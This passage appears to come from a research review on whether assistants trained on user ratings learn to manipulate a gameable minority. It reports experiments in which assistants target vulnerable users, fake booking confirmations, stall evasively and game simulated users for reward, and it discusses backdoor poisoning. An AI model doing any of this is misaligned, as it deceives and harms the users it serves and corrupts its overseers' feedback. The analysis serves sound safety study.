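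When someone deliberately rewards harmful replies, the assistant isn't manipulating them, because they get what they want. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users can change a model's behaviour for everybody, so a few such raters can harm other users.

### How reliable the cue has to be

The second premise can be tested with some arithmetic. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for real users.

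Let *p* be the share of users who are gameable. Suppose the assistant acts harmfully whenever it sees some cue, such as a phrase in the user's message. The cue appears for a proportion *t* of gameable users and a proportion *f* of everyone else. With *G* and *L* as before, targeting pays when

$$p\,t\,G > (1-p)\,f\,L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{t}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{L}{G}$$

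If 2% of users are gameable and *G* equals *L*, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Many cues that seem reliable would fail this test. For example, a cue that appears for 90% of gameable users and 10% of others would appear, among 1,000 users, for 18 of the 20 gameable users and 98 of the 980 others. By acting on this cue, the assistant would lose far more reward than it gained.

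The table gives the value that the cue's ratio of *t* to *f* must exceed. Where this value is below 1, harmful replies increase expected reward even without a cue.

| Gameable share of users | *G* is five times *L* | *G* equals *L* | *L* is five times *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 9 | 45 |
| 2% | 9.8 | 49 | 245 |
| 1 in 300 | 59.8 | 299 | 1,495 |

The cues in the scripted profiles easily met this standard. The notes made gameable users sound gullible and the others independent, so *t* was close to 1 and *f* close to 0. Red and blue belongings separated the two groups just as well.

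The assistant had no such help when both kinds of user opened with identical messages. If its rates of harmful replies there, 75% and 20%, are used for *t* and *f*, the ratio is 3.75. With equal gains and losses, targeting would then produce a net gain only if more than 21% of users were gameable. These rates may understate how selective the assistant could be, because half of its users were gameable and being more selective would have gained it little.

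Real people's writing is a poor guide to their personality. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models inferred personality traits from text, with correlations of only about 0.25 to 0.40. Suppose gameability were a trait of this kind, with scores that follow a bell curve, and an assistant flagged the 2% of users who seemed most gameable. With a correlation of 0.40, it would catch about 12% of the users who really were in the top 2% and wrongly flag about 1.8% of the rest. Users in the top 2% would therefore be roughly 7 times as likely to be flagged as other users.

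But weak cues can add up. If two independent cues are each seven times as common among gameable users as among others, they appear together 49 times as often, which is the break-even point. An assistant with months of stored notes might have dozens of cues, although many would overlap. Reinforcement learning would also train it to spot whatever predicts a good rating.

Some users are much easier to recognize because they state their situation openly. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a program for detecting mental health crises in text conversations caught 96.7% of the cases involving suicide and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. The detection rate was therefore about 44 times the false-alarm rate. For psychosis, it was about 96 times as high. These ratios are imprecise because they depend on only 17 false alarms for suicide and 8 for psychosis,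 but they are roughly high enough to pick out a 2% minority.

They would fall short if gameable users were as rare as the severely vulnerable ones in Sharma and colleagues' sample. Also, the program searched for people in crisis, many of whom would rate harmful advice badly, so the same words would be a weaker sign that someone is gameable.

The threshold could move a long way in either direction depending on the balance between *G* and *L*. If independent users who dislike a reply leave without rating it, the assistant loses almost no reward by offending them, and a much weaker cue is enough. A separate score that penalised harmful replies would reduce *G* and increase *L*, and with a large enough penalty, targeting would lower the assistant's expected reward however good the cue. In Williams and colleagues' main experiments, the reward came almost entirely from the simulated user.

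### Enough examples to learn from

The researchers suspect that a gameable minority of 2% can shape a model because the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. They compare this to general knowledge, since a model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. In their experiment, targeting showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

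Research on deliberate tampering supports them. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that a roughly constant number of tampered examples could teach a model a hidden behaviour triggered by a cue, regardless of how much ordinary data the training set contained.

The parallel is limited because the trigger in those experiments was perfectly clean, so *f* was effectively zero and the share of tampered examples dropped out of the formula. With a noisy cue, the share matters because each false alarm reduces reward, and there are more false alarms per success when the minority is rarer.

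A large service would probably have enough examples. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving severe vulnerability. Only some of those users would be gameable, and fewer still would leave a rating, but over several months even a small fraction would provide a lot of training data.

However, the simulation may have exaggerated the influence of a small group. Only the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, counted as positive examples. If the gameable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs-ups would have this effect only if gameable users were unusually likely to give them.

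The conclusion also assumes that developers train on user feedback directly, but some have found reasons not to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in public use, describes an attempt to predict which replies would earn a thumbs-up. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so using the predictions as a reward would have encouraged flattery. The developers decided to use the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

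This reduces the pressure towards manipulation but does not remove it, because training on the top-ranked replies still favours whatever users like. Williams and colleagues saw similar harmful behaviour when their assistant was trained only to imitate its best-rated conversations.

### Objections to the simulated users

Even someone who accepts the three premises might doubt that the experiment supports the conclusion, because the simulated users were so artificial.

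The rating instructions are the obvious thing to criticise. In them, the researchers stated what each user wanted to hear in the therapy conversations, told the rating model to keep scores low unless a reply clearly matched it, and added that the user hated replies that refused to engage. An honest reply had almost no chance of a top rating, so the researchers had decided in advance which behaviour to reward.

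No one had decided that the assistant would learn manipulation despite its safety training, or instructed it to treat users differently. This supports the claim about training but adds no evidence for the claim about people. Another problem, for the argument about a minority of users, is that the 2% result comes from therapy talk, where the instructions were most explicit. The booking instructions were much less leading. In the setting with risky actions, the rating model was told that the user was emotional and would rate replies according to how they felt.

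The assistant might also have learned to please a copy of itself, using quirks that no person shares, because the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, often played both the assistant and the rater. Two findings count against this. First, the assistant and rater were sometimes different models. Llama rated the Gemma assistants in most settings, and they learned harmful behaviour too, while GPT-4o-mini rated a Llama assistant in the setting with risky actions. Second, the harmful replies were readable encouragement and lies, which a separate judge model could usually recognise.

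Williams and colleagues did not report training the same assistant in the same setting with different raters, so the rater's quirks could have affected what the assistant learned. Removing the script would not solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than real participants.

The researchers admit a different weakness in the setting with risky actions, where every simulated user who takes the harmful action enjoys it. They respond with a version of the minority argument, that an assistant might learn which users are likely to have a good experience, at least in the short term, and encourage only them. They did not test this, and it would be harder than in therapy talk because the assistant would have to predict how an action will turn out. In therapy talk, the user had already made their wishes fairly clear.

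For many risky actions, however, the assumption is more plausible than it looks. One simulated user asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax after work. Plenty of real people would enjoy their first evening of bingo and thank the assistant for suggesting it, including some who would later develop a gambling problem. The timing of the harm matters most, because if it usually comes after the user rates the assistant, the assistant hardly needs to predict anything to get a good rating.

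The conversations were also very short, with one reply from the assistant in the therapy and political settings and two in the other two settings. Many of the most worrying conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe were far longer. Some users who believed they were being persecuted exchanged 30 to 50 messages or more with Claude, which kept confirming their suspicions.

Longer conversations would give the assistant more cues, which could make gameable users easier to recognise. They would also give users time to act on the advice, regret it and rate it lower. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether users discover the harm before they give their last rating.

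### Failures that need no vulnerable minority

The false booking confirmation avoids most of these difficulties because users can't see the tool's output, whatever their personalities. In the formula, *p* is close to 1, so the assistant has almost no users to avoid and doesn't need a cue to identify them.

*G* still needs evidence. Real travellers dislike both errors and being lied to, so a false confirmation probably receives a higher reward than an honest admission only if the app collects immediate ratings.

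The other failures depend more on who the users are. Only some users would reward an assistant for encouraging theft or drug use, and the assistant has to find them. Political agreement falls in between. Many people like an assistant that shares their views, and their questions often reveal those views, but far fewer would reward praise for Stalin.

All of this concerns whether the incentive to manipulate transfers to real people. If the premises hold, an assistant could learn to manipulate a small number of real people from their ratings, and the experiment makes that believable. The case is stronger for hidden failures such as the false confirmation, because it does not depend on a rare kind of user or on a cue that nobody has yet found in real conversations.

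The argument gives much less support to the claim that behaviour transfers. An assistant that had learned to identify gameable users by the colour of their belongings might encourage harmful habits in any real person with a red armband, gameable or not. One that had learned to look for gullibility in its notes might behave well with real users because real notes rarely describe anyone as gullible. Either assistant could still harm people, but the pattern it learned in the simulation would not reliably predict whom.

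A result obtained with scripted users cannot show whether the manipulation would have the same effect on real people. The simulated transplant patient skipped a dose because of a model's estimate and a random draw, while a real patient might have called the hospital instead.

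## How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Several teams have given people and simulated users the same tasks and compared their messages, their ratings and the assistant's success. None of these studies used an assistant trained to manipulate, so they offer only indirect evidence. They show differences between simulators and people, some of which could make manipulation look easier or harder in simulation than it is with real people.

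### Customer-service conversations

Zhou and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. Normally a language model plays the customer, working from a short description of what the customer wants. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead, with three people attempting each of 165 tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

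They combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\Big)$$

The four *D* scores cover the customer's style, way of giving information, way of seeking clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. Each averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain polite words. If the figure is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score on that measure is

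$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the model's ratings of a conversation and the ratings from the person who took part in it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

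Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7 on the index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. DeepSeek's lowest component score was for style, at 45.1, compared with 87.4 for people.

Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and to cooperate when the assistant made mistakes. In one airline task, the human customer bluntly repeated that the assistant had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing which reservation was right and let the assistant continue. Most general-purpose simulators overstated the assistant's success rate, which was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

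The evidence that simulators lack frustration is weaker. The researchers counted emotional and accusatory words in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. In a subset of 50 tasks, emotional words appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's. The participants were also acting and had no refund of their own at stake, so real customers may be much angrier than either the participants or the simulators.

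Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans, but it used emotional words less often and its index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training a simulator on human behaviour made it resemble real users more closely, but only in some respects. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 21.4 million interactions from sources such as chat logs and online discussions. It scored 93.2 for reactions, almost the same as the 93.5 for people. But its overall index was only 75.4, because its ratings and the assistant's success rates matched the human results less closely than DeepSeek's did.

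The index's creators also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had already rated. It overrated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. Simulated raters may therefore overrate an assistant's manner but not its results. This doesn't show how they would rate a false booking confirmation, because participants could see some of the assistant's tool use and the simulated travellers in the booking experiment could not.

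People's ratings were a poor guide to whether the assistant had changed the right records. τ-bench checks the final database against the expected result, and people judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. Some of these conversations probably reached acceptable solutions that the check didn't recognise, and τ-bench has known faults. In others, the customer may not have noticed a real failure, and mistakes like that allow a false confirmation to earn a good rating.

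### Coding and writing

People with real needs may behave differently from paid participants playing a part. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 ChatGPT conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, all from WildChat. A language model extracted each user's goal, and each of 24 simulators then pursued those goals in new conversations with an assistant.

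The researchers wanted to know whether a simulator produces the same mix of behaviour as real users. A language model described how each user made requests, responded to the assistant, gave background and so on. The researchers converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If *P* is the share of real users in each cluster and *Q* the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

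$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical. For comparison, the researchers measured the divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
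| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (fine-tuned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Every simulator was much further from real users than real users were from each other. Larger models were not reliably closer, but a combination of two simulators with different habits was closer than either alone. Part of the gap may come from the assistants, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model. UserLM-8b's results may be too favourable, since its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

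HumanLM-opinion was among the simulators that most closely resembled real users in coding, but it had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 models in customer service. A simulator's realism in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will be realistic in another, such as a conversation about gambling or loneliness.

A low divergence also would not guarantee that a simulator represents rare users, such as a gameable minority. By the formula above, a simulator that perfectly matched 98% of users and never behaved like the other 2% would have a divergence of only about 0.01.

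### Differences between groups of speakers

A simulator may also resemble some people more than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt τ-bench's shopping tasks in English, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, and measured difficulty by how often the assistant had succeeded in five attempts with GPT-4o playing the customer. Each participant attempted four of them.

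The assistant succeeded in an average of 45.2% of tasks with American participants, close to its 50% average with simulated customers. But the simulated success rates were much too low for some tasks and much too high for others. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Chance probably explains some of the error on the hardest tasks, because a task the assistant failed five times out of five could still be possible. But the researchers compared every group of participants with the same simulated results, so chance in those results cannot explain differences between groups.

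The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is measured as in the User-Sim Index, but in percentage points.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| White American speakers of Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
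| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between American dialects was too large to be due to chance, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part.

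The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was responsible. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people mainly to the user, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers. People misunderstood instructions or followed only some of them. Someone who reads carelessly may also miss a warning, or an inconsistency that would expose a lie.

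### When the simulated person changes

Even a realistic simulator could give misleading results in an experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two assistants people prefer, and shows both to the same simulated person. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the simulated person may not stay the same. They give the example of two health coaches:

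1. The researcher instructs two copies of a model to play a 30-year-old man, without mentioning how fit he is.
2. One copy talks to a coach who discusses exercise in technical terms, and the other to a coach who keeps to generalities.
3. Each copy fills in the missing details to suit its conversation. Technical talk about training suggests a serious athlete, so the first copy may write as an athlete and the second as someone less active.
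4. Each copy rates its coach. If the second coach gets the higher rating, he may be the better coach, or less active men may simply be easier to please.

In a real trial, the coach cannot change who the man was when he walked in. Let *A* be the coach, *L* what the researcher specified about the person, *X* everything left unspecified, and *Y* the rating. A real trial and a simulated one then average over different populations:

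$$\text{Real: } \sum_x E[Y \mid A, x, L]\,P(x \mid L) \qquad \text{Simulated: } \sum_x E[Y \mid A, x, L]\,P(x \mid A, L)$$

The only difference is that *A* appears in the last term of the simulated version, because the coach affects which kind of person the model plays.

An invented example shows how this could matter for manipulation. Suppose relaxed people rate a reply that encourages gambling at 8 and a warning at 7, while cautious people rate them at 5 and 4. Encouragement then raises either group's rating by 1 point. But suppose the simulator plays a relaxed person 80% of the time after encouragement and 30% of the time after a warning. The average ratings are then 7.4 and 4.9, so encouragement appears to raise ratings by 2.5 points. The extra 1.5 points arise because the simulator plays relaxed people more often after encouragement.

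An assistant trained on these ratings would be rewarded for replies that turn the simulated user into someone easier to please. This would be an artefact of the simulator, because a reply can't replace a real person with a different one. The same artefact could affect the case of the transplant patient who skipped a dose. When the assistant played down the risk, the model estimating the patient's behaviour may have simulated the patient being persuaded, or it may have inferred a more careless patient.

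To detect such changes, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people about things that the experiment should not affect, such as their race and citizenship. In one experiment, an assistant spoke either well or badly of a book, and the researchers compared the answers after each version. For each simulated person, let *p*<sub>good</sub>(*z*) be the share of trials that produced the answer *z* to a control question after the favourable version, and *p*<sub>bad</sub>(*z*) the share after the unfavourable one. The difference between the versions is

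$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|p_{\text{good}}(z) - p_{\text{bad}}(z)\big|$$

This measure, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap, although small samples push it above 0 by chance. The researchers ran similar tests with films and opinion surveys, mostly with 100 simulated people and 30 trials for each. They found substantial differences in many cases, but very small ones with two of the smaller models in the film experiment.

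Specifying more about each simulated person often reduced the problem. As the researchers added details, the measured effect of the assistant's attitude changed and then levelled off, which suggests that changes in the simulated population had distorted the original estimate. Adding answers to questions about the topic usually helped, but adding general facts such as region and income sometimes made the populations less alike. The experiments had no human comparison group, so they don't show how far the original estimates were from the effects on real people.

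### Evidence in favour of simulators

Simulators can still be good enough for some purposes. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant. They also had GPT-4o play the same users and had a separate judge rate the assistants.

With basic instructions, the simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, while real ones wrote about 16. The simulated average fell to about 24 words when the simulator received a profile of each user, covering traits such as typical message length, willingness to ask for clarification and style of feedback.

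The profiles also brought the simulated users' ratings closer to real people's. The researchers divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or document type, then checked whether simulated and human ratings gave the same ranking of the groups. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

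This is good evidence that simulators can help a developer choose between assistants, at less than 3% of the cost of human testing. It is weaker evidence that simulators can predict how a new user will react. The researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the simulator had information it would not normally have. Averaging by group also hides disagreements between individuals. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85% of the time.

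Social-science experiments come closer to manipulation, because they often test how messages change what people think. Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans. They described participants to GPT-4, asked it to predict their responses to each version of the experiment, and calculated 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies published after the model's training data ended.

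However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, about twice the size of the real ones according to Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote about the study. The correlation can still be high because doubling every prediction doesn't change it. Predictions were also less accurate for a second collection of 15 very large studies.

Most of these experiments measured what people said in surveys. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested how well language models predicted the results of 276 field experiments, which study behaviour in real settings, and reported 78% accuracy. The predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

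Anthis and colleagues (2025) support simulation in their position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, but they list five main challenges that remain unsolved: sycophancy, lack of diversity, bias, failure to generalise, and "alienness".

### Likely effects on manipulation experiments

These differences don't all push in the same direction, and researchers have measured only some of them.

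| Difference from people | Measured in these studies? | Likely effect in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| More positive ratings | Yes | Manipulation looks more rewarding only if it gets a larger bonus than honesty |
| More cooperation and politeness | Yes | Evasive replies meet too little resistance |
| More information given at once | Yes | Users are easier to tell apart |
| Less frustration | Partly | Bad replies cost the assistant too little |
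| Fewer misunderstandings | Partly | Careless readers are under-represented, so deception may look harder |
| Changes in the implied person | Yes, but not against people | Effects may look too large or too small |
| No loneliness, dependence or fatigue | No | Manipulation that exploits these looks harder |

Over-positive ratings seem the most obvious reason to expect simulated users to be easy to fool, but generosity alone would not teach an assistant to manipulate. Let *h* be the rating that people would give a reply and *b* the simulator's bonus on top. The simulated advantage of a manipulative reply *m* over an honest reply *a* is

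$$\big[h(m) - h(a)\big] + \big[b(m) - b(a)\big]$$

A bonus added equally to every rating cancels out when conversations are compared. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, for example, the assistant learned from the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, so adding a point to every rating would not have changed which ones were selected.

The bonus may well differ between replies, since GPT-5.1 overrated the assistant's manner much more than its overall performance. A warm reply that hides a problem could therefore gain more than a blunt one that admits it. None of these comparisons measured the bonus separately for manipulative and honest replies. El and Zou's test of sales pitches on both people and simulated buyers came closest, but very few of those pitches contained false claims.

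A simulator that exaggerates effects on ratings could distort training even if it ranks every reply correctly. Suppose flattery raises human ratings by 0.8 points and simulated ratings by 1.6, and a separate safety score deducts 1 point for it. Flattery would then raise the total score by 0.6 points in the simulation but lower it by 0.2 points with real people.

The evidence that simulated users are too cooperative is stronger, because both customer-service studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people. In the booking experiment, the assistant sometimes stalled by asking for more details after the tool had failed. Simulations probably overstate how well this kind of evasion works, because a real traveller may lose patience and leave when a cooperative simulated one would keep answering.

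Loneliness and dependence are harder to study with simulated users, because they develop over time and outside the conversation. A researcher can describe a simulated user as dependent on the chatbot, as Williams and colleagues did, but that user has not spent months confiding in it and loses nothing if it disappears. Simulations may understate the danger to people who rely on a chatbot for company or who are too tired to question its advice.

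None of these comparisons tested whether simulated raters reproduce the way human ratings change with mood or context, such as when a person is tired or has just used a better assistant.

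## How skills learned against simulated users fare with other simulators and with people

Comparing messages and ratings can show that a simulated user is unrealistic, but not how much this harms an assistant trained with it. To measure the harm, researchers train an assistant with one simulated user and then test it with another simulator or a person. Most of these studies look at ordinary skills such as editing text or changing a booking, and a few look at persuasion. Their results are still relevant to manipulation because an assistant learns to manipulate through the same training.

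### Tests on unfamiliar simulators

Swapping one simulator for another is cheap, and it exposes tricks that depend on a single model's quirks. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a persuader whose skill survived the swap. One model, the sender, argued for a claim taken from collections of human debates. Another model, the receiver, chose one of seven stances on the claim. The receiver stayed fixed during training, and the sender's reward was

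$$r = v(a) - \hat{v}(\mu_0)$$

Here *v(a)* is the value to the sender of the receiver's final stance *a*, and the second term is the value the sender could have expected from the receiver's prior beliefs. A small Llama model trained this way became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its gains carried over to receivers built on different models.

The sender had therefore learned something more general than how to persuade one particular receiver, but it may not work on people. Language models learn from much the same text and then go through similar training to be helpful, so they may share weaknesses that people lack. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the receiver's changes of mind looked reasonable in 149 transcripts, but nobody tried to persuade them. Cheng and You also cite an earlier study in which models' scores for persuasiveness agreed poorly with human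 judgements.

Their framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about influencing a rational listener by choosing what to reveal, without lying. Persuading someone this way isn't necessarily manipulative, but leaving out a risk to get them to act against their own interests would be.

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lost its skill when the simulated user changed. The agent handled requests that required changes to a database, and its reward depended on whether the database ended up in the correct state. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The researchers trained two copies of the agent and varied only the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. At 0.1 the customer nearly always used the most likely wording, while at 1.0 its messages varied more.

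The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and sooner. It also kept its high scores when DeepSeek played the customer in tests. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

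Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learned phrasings that got the predictable customer to give extra hints or convenient answers. That is their interpretation of the scores, but the training method makes it plausible. They used a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs a group of conversations on the same task and compares their rewards. In the basic version, conversation *i* with reward *R*ᵢ gets an advantage of

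$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes the replies in conversations with a positive advantage more likely. If the customer always reacts in the same way, differences in reward within the group come mostly from the agent's own wording, so training can perfect a phrase that happens to work. If the customer's reactions vary, luck obscures such small advantages.

The reward in this experiment was based on the database, not on the simulated customer's judgment. The agent apparently still exploited the customer through the messages it could get the customer to write. An accurate reward is therefore not enough to prevent an assistant from overfitting to a simulated user.

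Phan and colleagues tested agents with the largest number of unfamiliar simulators. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, a simulator they had fine-tuned on human conversations, including some in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained MIMESIS to display 13 awkward habits, such as changing its requirements midway or refusing to answer a clarifying question. They then tested both agents on eight kinds of task with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

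Some of these nine simulators overlapped with MIMESIS in their training. One, for instance, was trained on the same group of simulation tasks. If such overlap explained the result, MIMESIS should have helped more with the four purpose-built simulators than with the five general models, but the average advantage was 3.4 points for both groups. Phan and colleagues tested the agents only with simulators, so their results don't show whether the advantage extends to people.

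### One training method, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people. They trained several copies of one small assistant, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the simulated user. Every simulated user was built on the same larger Qwen model and pursued goals taken from real WildChat conversations. The judges and the training method, GRPO, also stayed the same, so any difference between the trained assistants should come from the simulator.

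The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 things that a good reply should do, and three models not used in the training checked each reply against it.

| Simulated user in training | How it worked | Checklist items met | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
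|---|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant before training | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-play | A model instructed to act as a user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | The first message came from a real user | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | Instructions included a trait, such as impatience | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | A model trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

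More realistic role-play produced better assistants, but the fine-tuned simulator produced the best one. Its advantage over basic role-play was largest in open-ended work (12.9 percentage points in creative writing), with no clear difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because success in creative writing depends on adapting to the user, while a maths problem has the same correct answer whoever asks it. Manipulation also depends heavily on the user, so the choice of simulator probably matters there too.

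The human trial recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list so that they could write about something familiar. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns, and at least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants.

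| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing user made no detectable difference to people. It would have looked very successful during development, because the assistant's score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

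Even a test on an unfamiliar simulator would have been misleading. When Suh and colleagues paired the same assistant with the fine-tuned simulator, which it had not trained with, it scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the untrained assistant. One likely reason is that the judge models used in training also gave these scores, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those models rate highly. The tasks were also broader than those in the human trial. The test did rank the assistants correctly, with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scoring 82.5. Success with unfamiliar simulators, such as Cheng and You or Phan and colleagues report, is therefore some evidence that an assistant has improved but weak evidence that people would notice the improvement.

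Basing the role-playing user on newer and larger models did not significantly improve the assistants trained with it. A larger fine-tuned simulator did produce a better assistant, raising the share of checklist items met from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user. Their largest simulator had only 32 billion parameters, but Phan and colleagues' result with GPT-5.5 suggests that the problem persists in much more capable models.

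Suh and colleagues' trial is good evidence that realistic messages help a skill transfer to people, but their work doesn't test what happens when an assistant can earn reward by manipulating the user. The reward came entirely from separate judge models, so flattering the user raised it only if the judges also scored the flattery well, or if the user then wrote something easier to answer. In terms of the training objective introduced earlier, they improved P, the situations in which the assistant practises, and left R unchanged.

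### Simulators with too little variety

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, attribute poor transfer to what they call simulator collapse. Language models tend to give their most typical response far too often, which is called mode collapse. A model playing the user therefore keeps playing nearly the same user, and the assistant learns what works on that user.

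One of their tests is Persuasion for Good, in which the assistant tries to persuade someone to give to charity. An invented example in that setting shows how the problem arises. Suppose a story about one sick child gets a donation from 90% of sentimental people and 10% of everyone else, while a plain account of the charity's work gets one from 50% of both groups. If *s* is the share of sentimental people, the story succeeds at a rate of

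$$0.9s + 0.1(1 - s) = 0.1 + 0.8s$$

which beats the plain account only when *s* is above 50%. Suppose that 30% of real people are sentimental, but the simulator plays a sentimental donor 90% of the time. The story then succeeds with 82% of simulated donors, so the assistant learns to tell it to everybody. With real people it succeeds 34% of the time, and the assistant would have done better without the training.

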